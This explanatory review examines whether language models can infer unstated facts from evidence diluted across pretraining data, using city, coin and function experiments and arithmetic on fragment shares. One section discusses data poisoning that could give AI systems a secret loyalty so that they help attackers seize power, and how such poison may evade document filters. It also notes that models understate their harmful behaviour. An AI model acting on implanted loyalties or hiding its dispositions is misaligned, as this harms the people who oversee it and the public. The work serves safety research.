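# Can language models infer unstated facts from evidence diluted across pretraining data?

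## What the question is, and how thin the evidence would be

Language models learn some facts that their training text never states. In the standard example, from *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-3.5, a chat model from OpenAI, on short documents about a place they called "City 50337". The documents described where it lay relative to known cities, such as its distance from Santiago or that it was north of Kinshasa. None gave the city's real name, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. The researchers then asked the model which city it was, with none of those documents in the prompt. The correct answer was Paris. Across five hidden cities, the model named the right one a little over half the time.

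Every document in that training set was a clue to one of the five cities. Pretraining data contains trillions of words of web pages, books and code, and the clues to any particular unstated fact make up a minute part of it. Nearly all the published results come from small training sets made of clues, so they don't directly show whether models can still infer a fact when the clues are that diluted.

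### Inductive out-of-context reasoning

Treutlein and colleagues call what the model did inductive out-of-context reasoning (inductive OOCR), which means inferring an unstated fact from many separate training documents and using it later with none of those documents in the prompt.

Their formal version starts from a latent *z*, which the documents jointly imply. They draw training documents from a distribution φ_T(*z*) and test questions from a different distribution φ_E(*z*). Both depend on *z*, but the questions look nothing like the documents, and a model can do well on them only if it has learned *z* from the documents. In the example, *z* is the identity of City 50337. The documents give distances and directions, and the questions ask what country the city is in or what people eat there. A latent can also be a number, such as the bias of a coin, or a disposition. *Out-of-Context Abduction*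 (2025) classes a model's ability to describe the behaviour shown in its training examples as inductive OOCR.

A fragment is a training document that carries partial evidence about a latent but does not reveal it alone. For example, a distance of 11,800 kilometres from Santiago puts City 50337 somewhere on a circle around Santiago. If the figures were exact, a second distance would narrow that to about two places and a third would usually decide between them, but the researchers added noise of up to 200 kilometres and then rounded. Fragments are therefore implicit evidence, whereas a document containing the sentence "City 50337 is Paris" would be explicit evidence, and even one would change the experiment completely.

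This kind of inference is easily confused with in-context learning and recall. If someone pasted two hundred of the distances into a prompt and asked for the city, the model could use the evidence in the prompt to answer. That is in-context learning, which Google treats in its generative AI glossary as another name for putting examples in the prompt. A model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France is using recall, because its training data contained that statement, or something close to it, many times.

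Inferring an unstated fact is harder to distinguish from joining two stated facts at answer time. A model may have read who Y's closest friend is and when that friend was born. To answer when Y's closest friend was born, it has to combine the two facts without writing out the steps. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that a model can fail at this even when it recalls each fact separately. Each of those facts was still stated in some document, whereas no document states the fact that the model would have to infer about City 50337.

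The inference probably also happens at a different time, during training rather than when the model answers. Treutlein and colleagues found that the same model did badly when they put the fragments in its prompt. They conclude that it probably learned the latent during training, rather than recalling memorised distances and solving the puzzle when asked. This evidence about the mechanism is indirect, but if their conclusion is right, the way the fragments are spread over training could matter as well as how many there are.

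### How training works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it predicts each token from the ones before it. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes training as a repeated cycle of two passes. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions for a batch, a group of examples that it processes together. In the backward pass, the training program works out which direction to change each of the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error on that batch. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, which is called a gradient step. Each step averages a document's effect on the weights with the effects of everything else in the batch.

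Pretraining is the first and by far the longest run of these steps, and it uses a huge general corpus. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter run on data chosen for some purpose. According to Google, it typically uses hundreds or thousands of examples. Many developers now add a third stage, midtraining, which trains on selected documents after general pretraining and before the training for chat or particular tasks.

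*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose training data is fully open. The model with 7 billion weights was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, in batches of 4,194,304 tokens, and then midtrained on 100 billion more. The city experiment used 25,225 documents in batches of 32, or fewer than 800 steps.

### Count, share and gap

People who ask whether an inference survives "dilution" may have any of three quantities in mind.

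- **Count** is the absolute number of fragments that the model sees.
- **Share** is the fragments' fraction of all training tokens (or of all examples, where a study reports that).
- **Gap** is the number of training steps between one fragment about a latent and the next.

Strictly, dilution means lowering the evidence's share of the training data by adding unrelated data, while the number of pieces of evidence stays the same. This increases the number of training steps between them, unless the batch size also grows.

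Other changes to the training recipe can alter the count, share or gap without altering the other two. Doubling both the corpus and the number of fragments doubles the count but leaves the share and gap unchanged. Moving all the fragments into one week of a three-month run greatly shrinks the gap for that week but leaves the count and share unchanged. If an experiment only adds unrelated text and the inference fails, we can't tell whether the low share or the long gap was responsible.

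Researchers who study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change how a model behaves, already distinguish the number of planted documents from their share of the data. Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested a fixed number of documents instead. The choice has large practical consequences, because under a fixed percentage the attacker must plant more documents as the corpus grows. The attacker can choose how many documents to plant, but their share depends on how much other text the developer adds.

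### 5,045 fragments in a trillion tokens

What follows is arithmetic, not an experiment. Suppose that the fragments about City 50337 lay scattered through a pretraining corpus of one trillion tokens.

The 5,045 fragments contained only about a thousand separate facts, each in five wordings. Treutlein and colleagues compared each hidden city with 500 known ones, asked for both distance and direction, and phrased each question five ways, which makes 5,000 (comparisons among the hidden cities account for the other 45). They did not try to find out how few fragments would be enough, so 5,045 is not an established minimum.

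Take 50 tokens as the length of a fragment. This is an assumption. The sample distance document runs to 13 words, or about 63 with the standing instructions that preceded every question, so 50 tokens is a middling guess. Then:

- 5,045 fragments × 50 tokens = 252,250 tokens
- 252,250 ÷ 1,000,000,000,000 = about 0.000025% of the corpus
- 1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 5,045 = one fragment per 198 million tokens

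With batches of 4 million tokens, the whole run takes 250,000 steps, and a fragment appears about once every 50 steps. Each fragment makes up 50 of the 4 million tokens in its batch, or 1/80,000.

The batch size is realistic. With the 4,194,304 tokens that Ettinger and colleagues report for their 7-billion-weight model, the gap would be 47 steps and the fragment would fill about 1/84,000 of its batch. Their 32-billion-weight model used batches twice as large, which would halve the gap to 24 steps but also halve the fragment's share of its batch, so bigger batches don't obviously help.

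A trillion tokens is a small corpus by current standards. Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 8 trillion for the main pretraining stage of SmolLM3, another open model. The table shows the same 5,045 fragments in several settings, still at 50 tokens each and with the batch sizes above. For midtraining, it uses batches of about 2.1 million tokens, the size Ettinger and colleagues report for that stage of the smaller model.

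| Where the 5,045 fragments lie | Share | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The original fine-tuning set | 20% of examples | none: about six in every batch |
| Midtraining, 100 billion tokens | 0.00025% | 9 steps |
| Pretraining, 1 trillion tokens | 0.000025% | 50 steps |
| Pretraining, 5.93 trillion tokens | 0.000004% | 280 steps |

From the first row to the third, the share falls by a factor of roughly 800,000, while the count stays the same.

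In a randomly shuffled corpus, the fragments would appear every 50 steps only on average, and the longest gap would probably exceed 400 steps. Only about fifty of the 250,000 batches would contain two fragments, so nearly every clue would have to affect the model without another clue in the same batch. In the original experiment, a single step could combine half a dozen clues about the same city.

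A fragment's share of the tokens in a training step is also only a rough guide to its influence. Tokens that a model predicts badly tend to change the weights more than tokens it predicts well. The distance to an unfamiliar "City 50337" is hard to predict at first, so a fragment may account for more than 1/80,000 of the update in its step. But most of its 50 tokens are ordinary wording, and only the last few carry the evidence. The fine-tuning run scored the model only on its answers, whereas ordinary pretraining also scores it on the wording. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but the fragment's influence is small either way.

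### Why the answer matters

One reason the question matters is the removal of dangerous knowledge. A developer who doesn't want a model to learn a hazardous fact, such as a step in making a pathogen, can delete every document that states it. Treutlein and colleagues point out that implicit evidence may remain, for instance in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. If models can piece this evidence together at pretraining scale, deleting the explicit statements doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone, and someone reading the corpus would find no single sentence that taught it. If the evidence is too diluted for models to make the inference, deletion is a much better safeguard. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to do this in contexts that matter for safety, because the inferences would be far more complex than locating a city on a map. They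 were judging GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they also found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

In data poisoning, someone puts the fragments of evidence into the training data on purpose. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its publisher calls a rough research note, describes attackers who use poisoned data to give advanced AI systems a secret loyalty, so that the systems later help them seize power. The obvious defence is to filter out suspicious documents, but if a model can infer a disposition from documents that only imply it, each document may look harmless to a filter that reads them one at a time.

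The level of concern depends on how much poisoned data an attack needs. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that teaching a model a general goal probably takes more poisoned data than teaching it a simple backdoor, which is just a set response to a set trigger. If so, trace amounts are less worrying, and a filter has more chances to catch some of the poisoned data. The post says that nobody has measured how much more data a general goal takes.

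There is already evidence that fine-tuning on narrow data can have wide effects. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples misbehaves broadly. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a research abstract reporting that narrow fine-tuning can produce both misalignment and backdoors, and that filtering out suspicious data may not prevent them. These results don't show whether a few thousand documents in a trillion tokens would have similar effects.

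### Three views

*Connecting the Dots* gives both sides of the disagreement. It notes that inference during pretraining could be harder than in its experiments, because real data is varied and full of irrelevant documents, but that the variety could also help. Since then, the argument has had to draw largely on related work about poisoning, how models acquire facts in pretraining, and synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which is further training on model-written documents, styled as ordinary text, that assert or presuppose a chosen claim.

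On the first view, a model can infer a fact from diluted evidence if there are enough fragments, because they add up across training no matter how much unrelated text lies between them.

On the second view, dilution prevents inference because each fragment changes the model only slightly, and that change fades or gets overwritten before the model sees enough other fragments to form a pattern.

The third view is that what a model learns from scattered evidence in pretraining may have no visible effect until a small amount of further training brings it out. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a similar view of character, in which a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training elicits and refines one of them.

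## What models inferred when the evidence was the whole training set

The three views disagree about dilution, but all assume that models can make the inference when the evidence is concentrated. How reliably models do so is the baseline for any diluted experiment. If a model names a hidden city only about half the time when every document is about hidden cities, a failure at pretraining scale might have little to do with dilution.

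Most of the evidence comes from *Connecting the Dots*, whose five tasks differ in the kind of latent information the model has to infer and in how much evidence it gets.

### Ruling out lucky guesses

A model that has learned nothing might still answer "Paris" when asked for the real name of City 50337, because Paris is famous. The original, untrained model is a poor comparison because it usually refuses to answer questions about a code it has never seen.

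For most open-ended questions, Treutlein and colleagues set a baseline by keeping the correct answer fixed and shuffling the names in the questions. For example, they measured how often the fine-tuned model answered "Paris" regardless of which code the question mentioned. A model that answers "Paris" equally often for every code hasn't learned which code stands for Paris. With 19 hidden functions, a model that always named one of the 19 but didn't know which name went with which function would score 1 in 19. For multiple-choice questions about the cities, where refusals were not a problem, they used the model before fine-tuning as the baseline.

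### Cities, functions and hidden bits

The city task, Locations, used ten GPT-3.5 models, each trained for one pass over 25,225 examples. When asked for a city's name without options, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They assigned 57% probability to the right local dish when the wrong options came from nearby countries, although answering also requires linking the city to its country.

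The researchers chose Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, which GPT-3.5 was already inclined to name, because the models had trouble with less famous places. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. They could tell Paris from London but struggled to tell it from a small French city. The same model would therefore probably score below 56% on an obscure latent.

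In Functions, each document was a few lines of Python that applied a function with a meaningless name, such as "rkadzu", to a whole number and printed the result. There were 19 functions, including *x* + 14 and *x* mod 2. The training set had 96,000 examples, of which about 5,000 were relevant to any one question. After training, GPT-3.5 could write a correct definition for most of the simpler functions. It could also work backwards from an output to an input, although the training examples only went from input to output. In a separate run with larger constants, it could define *x* + 883, which is unlikely to have come up often in pretraining.

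The results varied by function, though. The model defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of having learned *x* + 5, often answering *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead. The researchers offer some guesses about why, including noise. Combining two functions, by applying one to the other's output, was harder still. The researchers trained the model to do this with eight of the functions and tested it on the nine others that return numbers, where it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points.

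Parity Learning used eight variables with random names, each with a hidden value of 0 or 1. Each document showed whether the sum of four to six of them was odd or even, so most documents didn't reveal any single value (a few did, when repeated variables cancelled out). After training on 32,000 documents, GPT-3.5 put 80% probability on the correct value on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, also beat the baseline, after 384,000 documents. Its 8-billion-weight version was better at stating the values than the 70-billion-weight one. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, but the Llama result is a reason not to assume that the ability simply grows with size.

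### A latent with no name

Unlike the tasks above, Mixture of Functions gave the model no name to attach its conclusion to. For each training run, the researchers picked two functions out of five, such as *x* − 1 and 3*x*. Each document showed three inputs and their outputs from one of the two functions, with no hint that every document used the same two. The model trained on 6,000 of these documents.

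GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. When the researchers listed all five functions and asked which ones it could have been using, it beat the baseline but did poorly in absolute terms. A model can therefore fit the individual examples very well and still be bad at stating what they have in common.

Of the five tasks, this one is the most like pretraining in one respect, because evidence for an unstated fact about the world rarely comes labeled with a code name. The results were weak, even though the questions began with an example in the training format, with the outputs blanked out. The researchers found that including this example improved the answers, and they acknowledge that the model still had to associate the latent with a particular format.

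### Why the coins need at least 122 flips

In Coins, each document reported one flip of one of four coins. Two coins were fair, one favoured heads, and one favoured tails by the same amount. Half of the models trained on biases of 0.7 and half on biases of 0.8. A single flip gives almost no evidence of a coin's bias, but we can calculate how many flips any learner would need to infer it.

Suppose that a coin lands heads either 70% or 80% of the time, and that both are equally likely beforehand. The best strategy is to count the heads and compare the count with a cut-off. After 20 flips, we'd expect 14 heads from one coin and 16 from the other, but chance typically moves the count by about two either way, so the two cases overlap heavily. More flips help because the expected difference grows in proportion to their number, while the chance variation grows only with its square root. For a 10%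 error rate, the usual approximation gives

*n* ≈ (1.28 × (√(0.7 × 0.3) + √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 121

Treutlein and colleagues calculated the exact number of flips as 122. With that many flips, the expected counts are about 85 and 98, and a cut-off near 92 gives the right answer 90% of the time. Reaching 95% takes 200 flips.

The information in the flips sets this minimum, so no learner can manage with fewer, however capable it is and whatever other text surrounds them. Rereading the same flips doesn't help meet the minimum, because it adds no new information. The models had 1,500 rows per coin, about twelve times the minimum, and went through them four times.

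With that much data, the models did learn something about the bias. The researchers asked each model whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8 and measured the probability it gave each answer. These probabilities revealed which bias the model had trained on for 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. But every model gave 0.8 the higher probability, even those trained on 0.7. The models also exaggerated the bias when predicting flips. For a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, they predicted heads more than 90% of the time. GPT-4 could reliably distinguish biased coins from fair ones, but GPT-3.5 couldn't.

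Each training step used four rows, so a given coin came up about once per step. The models must have combined evidence from at least dozens of steps rather than finding the pattern within a single batch. This gives some support to the idea that fragments of evidence accumulate, although the steps were consecutive and all about coins.

The evidence in Coins also might not survive in a real corpus. Each coin had only 30 different texts (15 ways of presenting a flip, with two outcomes each), and the bias lay entirely in how often each text appeared. Developers commonly remove duplicate documents before pretraining, which here would leave each coin with as many heads as tails and remove the evidence of bias.

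### How much evidence the models had to spare

Only the Coins floor comes from Treutlein and colleagues; the floors for the other tasks are rougher estimates. For example, eight unknown bits need eight independent sums, because each sum supplies at most one bit.

| Task | Training documents relevant to one question | Approximate floor |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 5,045 | a handful |
| Functions | about 5,000 | a few |
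| Mixture of Functions | 6,000 | a few |
| Parity Learning | up to 32,000 | 8 |
| Coins | 1,500 per coin, read four times | 122 |

In every task except Coins, the models had hundreds or thousands of times more evidence than an ideal reasoner would need. We can't conclude that they needed that much, because Treutlein and colleagues left the question of how much is required to later work. The requirement could be anywhere between the ideal reasoner's minimum and the amount they used. This matters for pretraining because latents with 50 scattered fragments of evidence must be far more common than latents with 5,000.

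### What made the evidence concentrated

Every document in these training sets was relevant to one of a few latents. Each city accounted for a fifth of the examples and each coin for a quarter. Even documents about other latents were useful practice, since a distance from Tokyo to Santiago gives no information about Paris but trains the model in the same kind of prediction.

The documents also shared a narrow format. The wording varied, but every Locations document was a question about a distance or direction followed by its answer. In pretraining, one clue to a city might be in a flight timetable and the next in a novel, and the model would have to treat both as evidence about the same city.

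The random names also helped. "City 50337" had no other meaning that could interfere, and the same string linked all 5,045 fragments. In ordinary text, fragments about one thing often use different names for it, or none. The Locations documents also opened with an instruction explaining that a company had assigned the code numbers to real cities around the world. The same instruction came before the test questions.

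Finally, the training set contained no unrelated text, such as news articles or recipes, to pull the weights in other directions. Treutlein and colleagues list their purpose-built datasets as a limitation, but the name was the only one of these advantages they removed on its own.

### The same evidence can fail with a different training method

Models sometimes fail to infer unstated facts even when the evidence is concentrated. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the Locations and Functions tasks with Gemma 3 12B, Google's open model. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. With extra weights in every layer, the model made almost none of the inferences. With extra weights in a single, suitable layer, it did well on the function 3*x* + 2 and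 had some success in identifying Tokyo.

They suspect that training a single layer works better because it avoids overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely and generalises badly. They also trace many of these inferences to one fixed vector that fine-tuning adds to the model's internal activity.

The implications for pretraining are unclear. Pretraining changes every layer, and training every layer failed here, but a model trained on trillions of varied tokens has much less opportunity to overfit to a few thousand fragments. The result does show that the training method can determine whether a model makes the inference at all, even when the documents stay the same. An experiment that diluted the evidence and also changed the method would therefore be hard to interpret.

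### Models that describe their own habits

Later work studied hidden dispositions rather than hidden facts. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices that weren't labelled as risky, and the models could then report their tendency to take risks. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model is asked to describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries and answers "Risk-seeking".

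The finding holds in open models. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of the original settings and measured the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour. The share was 100% for risky choices, 82–85% for writing insecure code, and only 56–72% for a game in which the model tries to get someone to say a secret word. As a rough control, the paper applied what a model had learned about risk to the questions about code, and vice versa, and the scores fell to 10–22%.

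One of their questions was whether the model preferred risk or safety. That question is quite close to the training task, since a model that has learned to favour risky options might pick the word "risk" without working out anything about itself. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran a test that is harder to pass this way. They invented preferences for 100 characters, such as how much Macbeth cares about ceiling height and four other features when he buys a flat. They drew the weight for each feature at random, from −100 to +100, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character. The weights never appeared in the data.

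When the researchers asked the models to state the weights, the correlation between the stated weights and those the models actually used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats doesn't explain the result.

This may be the most useful fine-tuning result on dilution. Each character had only 50 fragments, a hundredth as many as each hidden city, and they made up 1% of the examples. The other 99% were choices in the same format, however, so they were hardly unrelated text. The researchers left the training settings at OpenAI's defaults, so the models may have seen each choice more than once.

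A first test can also understate what a model has learned. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models had no new evidence about the test characters, so they must have got better at reporting what they had already learned.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what these reports involve. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* interprets the risk result as requiring privileged access to the model's own internals. Plunkett and colleagues leave open the simpler possibility that training a model to choose in a certain way also trains it to describe itself that way. Either explanation would count as inductive OOCR, because none of the documents contained the description.

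Models describe their own habits much less accurately when nobody used a special dataset to instil them. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models how they would behave in nine kinds of test, such as whether they would give up a correct answer under pressure. Given only a description of the situation, the models made predictions that had a correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour. Their predictions about capable AI agents in general matched their own behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.16. The models' self-predictions seem to reflect a general theory of how AI systems behave rather than knowledge of their own behaviour.

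The models acquired these habits in ordinary training, where the relevant evidence was presumably scattered among a great deal of other material. The result is weak evidence against expecting models to infer and report such dispositions at full scale, because nobody knows what evidence about these habits the training data contained. The models also understated their harmful behaviour, so some of the failure may be in reporting rather than inference.

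### From sports teams to politics

Terry (2026) tried a longer chain of inference in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*. He fine-tuned two copies of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B on answers to a single question, "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy trained on 99 answers naming teams from the American South and the other on 98 naming teams from coastal states, each for four passes. He predicted that the Southern model would become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal.

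Both models rated their support for nine political positions and parties from 0 to 9. Their ratings moved away from the original model's in similar ways, with no clear lean to either side. For example, both became more supportive of gun rights and abortion. Their explanations were sometimes incoherent. When asked to justify a rating on abortion, the coastal model once replied, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection."

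Terry suggests that the models may only have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually declined to do, or that the training may have damaged them. The datasets also may not have contrasted well, since several Southern states are on the coast. He did not ask either model which region its favourite teams came from, so we can't tell whether the models failed to learn the regional pattern or learned it without drawing any political conclusion.

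## The case that inference survives dilution

All the results so far come from concentrated evidence, so the case that inference survives dilution has to rest on other material. It has three parts. First, a model has less to learn if it learns one fact that explains many fragments than if it learns each fragment separately, wherever the fragments appear in the data. Second, the variety of pretraining data may help a model find that fact. Third, ordinary pretrained models already seem to know things that few documents state. *Connecting the Dots* makes the second argument in a single sentence. The rest of the case comes mainly from research on other questions.

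### One latent costs less than a thousand memorised facts

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) describes a hypothesis that language models, in compressing their training data, learn compact models of the process that produced it. Gurnee and Tegmark had maps and timelines in mind, so applying the hypothesis to scattered fragments of evidence extends their idea.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) makes the idea precise with the minimum description length principle. On this principle, the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest total message, counting both the explanation and whatever it leaves unpredicted:

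total length = length of the model + length of the data, given the model

Rough numbers for City 50337 show how this favours the latent. The distances in the training data run from 2,000 kilometres to about 20,000. A model that doesn't represent the city's location must spread its predictions over that 18,000-kilometre range, while one that represents the city as Paris only has to cover the noise, a window of about 400 kilometres. The window is 1/45 of the range, so identifying the city saves log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, on every distance.

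- Memorising 500 separate distances: 500 × 5.5 = 2,750 bits
- Picking out one place from a million: log₂ 1,000,000 = about 20 bits

If the model already knows where the other cities are, then by the fourth distance, learning the latent has saved at least as many bits as storing it takes. For an ideal compressor, the saving depends only on the number of distances, whatever the size of the corpus. Learning the latent would save the same number of bits if those distances were scattered through a trillion tokens.

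The argument may get stronger as models grow. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), larger models have a stronger bias towards solutions that compress well, so much so that a larger model can take less memory to store after training than a smaller one. The Llama 3 result on hidden bits doesn't fit this very well, because the smaller model was better at stating the values.

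However, real training is not an ideal compressor. It adjusts the weights in small steps, mostly toward large savings in bits. If predicting an average token takes 3 bits, a trillion tokens take 3 trillion, and learning what City 50337 is would save about a billionth of that. A model with spare capacity may pick up such a small saving, but the compression principle doesn't guarantee it. Even with concentrated evidence, GPT-3.5 learned to define *x* − 1 but not *x* + 5, although the two definitions are about equally short.

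A model could also compress the evidence without learning the fact. For example, it could learn something that predicts distances from City 50337 very well but is useless for any other question about the place. *Latent learning* (2025) raises the more general worry that what models compress into their weights may be tied too closely to a particular task or format. Mixture of Functions seems to be an example, because the model predicted the outputs almost perfectly but did poorly when asked which functions it was using.

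### How variety could help

*Connecting the Dots* gives no reason why diverse data might help, but one possibility is that the unstated fact explains more of the data than a narrower solution does. If clues to a city turn up in timetables, weather reports and novels, the city's identity explains all of them, while a solution that only predicts distances explains a small part.

The best support comes from Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that occur near it. In embeddings made from English Wikipedia, the months of the year form a circle in calendar order. The circle kept this order even when the researchers removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics, so the order doesn't depend on neighbouring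 months appearing in the same passage. They left out "May", which has other meanings.

Other words had supplied the missing information. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

Their mathematical account starts by giving each seasonal word *i* a peak time of year *t*ᵢ, with the word becoming more common near that time. The probability that two words appear together is then

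P(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*) × P(*j*) × [1 + K(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ)]

where K depends only on how far apart in the year the two peaks are. The strength of this pattern across the whole vocabulary grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Removing the months' co-occurrences changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries in the table, however large the table is. With enough seasonal words, the removal makes almost no difference.

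This makes it harder to remove a fact by deleting the passages that state it most directly. But the protection depends on many words carrying the latent, and the proof holds only as their number becomes very large, so neither applies to a latent that affects the use of only a few words.

### Maps and timelines inside models

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for knowledge of geography inside Meta's open Llama-2 models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model and recorded its internal activity at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts latitude and longitude from that activity, and tested it on places not used to fit it. For the 70-billion-weight model, the probe's R² was 0.91, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average position. A similar probe for the death years of historical figures, across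 3,000 years, reached 0.84.

The model seems to have pieced this map together from scattered clues, but it could have recalled some of it. All the places had Wikipedia articles, which commonly state coordinates, just as biographies state dates of death.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asked how much of the map comes from word co-occurrence alone. He fitted the same kind of probe to older word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context, and represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. He also tried entity vectors, each tied to one Wikipedia article, so different places called Paris have different vectors. The table gives his results for the places and people that have entity vectors. Pythia is another family of open models.

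| What the probe reads | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error | R² for year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

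Co-occurrence therefore accounts for much of the map. Llama-2 improves on it, mostly by putting places in the right country. Placing every town at its country's average position would be enough to give an R² of about 0.96. Within countries, even Llama-2 orders places poorly. When Barenholtz held out a whole continent, every probe did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. The failure was milder when Gurnee and Tegmark held out single countries, which their probes put in roughly the right direction but not in the right place.

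Barenholtz leaves open whether language models have an internal model of the world. His comparison can't show whether Llama-2's advantage comes from richer associations between words or from something different in kind.

Either explanation gives some support to the claim that inference survives dilution. Barenholtz found that the vectors for places further east lie closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and that the vectors for places further south lie closer to the one for "dengue". None of these words gives a coordinate, so the vectors must have combined implicit evidence from many documents. Karkada and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. If the chance of two US states appearing together in text depends only on the distance between them, their vectors form a rough map of the country.

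The probes don't show that a model can state what it has combined. Researchers used tens of thousands of labelled examples to read the positions out, whereas inductive OOCR requires the model to use the fact in its own answers. Gurnee and Tegmark did intervene on individual neurons, and they think the results show that Llama-2 uses these features. Some of the evidence on dates is also less secure. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that embeddings of book titles carry a signal of when the books appeared, even without the author's name, but it calls those results preliminary and says that changes in grammar might explain them.

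### Learning grammar from indirect evidence

Grammar allows a better-controlled test because researchers can delete sentences from a small corpus and retrain the model from scratch. Earlier work showed that models still learn many grammatical rules when trained without the sentences that contain the relevant construction. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) investigates what the models learn from instead.

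One of the 15 phenomena concerns words like "themselves", which have to agree with the right noun even when a clause comes in between. For example, patients who can sell a couch investigate "themselves", not "itself", because the word refers to the patients. A sentence with the same structure is direct evidence for this rule. "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" is indirect evidence, because it has the agreement but no intervening clause.

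The researchers trained five models of 67 million weights on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. They ranked every sentence by its support for each rule using influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training sentence counted for slightly more. They set aside the direct evidence, deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained. They compared the results with those from retraining after deleting 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

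Deleting the indirect evidence reduced accuracy more for all 15 phenomena and all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Shared vocabulary doesn't explain this, since deleting the 60,000 sentences worded most like the test sentences did less harm. More surprisingly, for the five phenomena with at least 60,000 sentences of direct evidence, deleting that many also did less harm. Direct evidence typically made up only about 6% of the 60,000 most influential sentences overall.

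This is good evidence that models learn from documents that bear on a rule only indirectly. Some of the larger losses may be less meaningful, because they tended to come from rules the models had barely learned in the first place. The researchers also didn't check by hand whether their filters had missed any direct evidence.

For dilution, the main problem is that 2.5% is a large share, about 100,000 times the share of the City 50337 fragments in a trillion tokens. The models trained on batches of 32 sentences, so a little over half of the batches would have contained a piece of the indirect evidence for a given rule. Dai and colleagues evaluated the models after 14 to 17 passes over the corpus. The models also learned a preference for one sentence over another, which is different from learning a fact they could state.

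### Joining facts without written reasoning

If pretraining left each fact isolated in its original wording, it would be hard for models to use those facts in new ways. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested this with questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" The model had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

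Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the questions that joined two facts and 34% of those that joined three. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 scored about 10% and 4%. With four facts, every model was at or near chance. For Gemini and Opus, the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which adds no information but gives the model more computation before it answers. Without this list, Gemini scored 46% and 18%.

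Lucky guesses can't explain much of this, because Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because that model has no setting to turn off its written reasoning. Greenblatt instead started each answer for it and marked any response that returned reasoning as wrong. He estimates a bit under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the scores.

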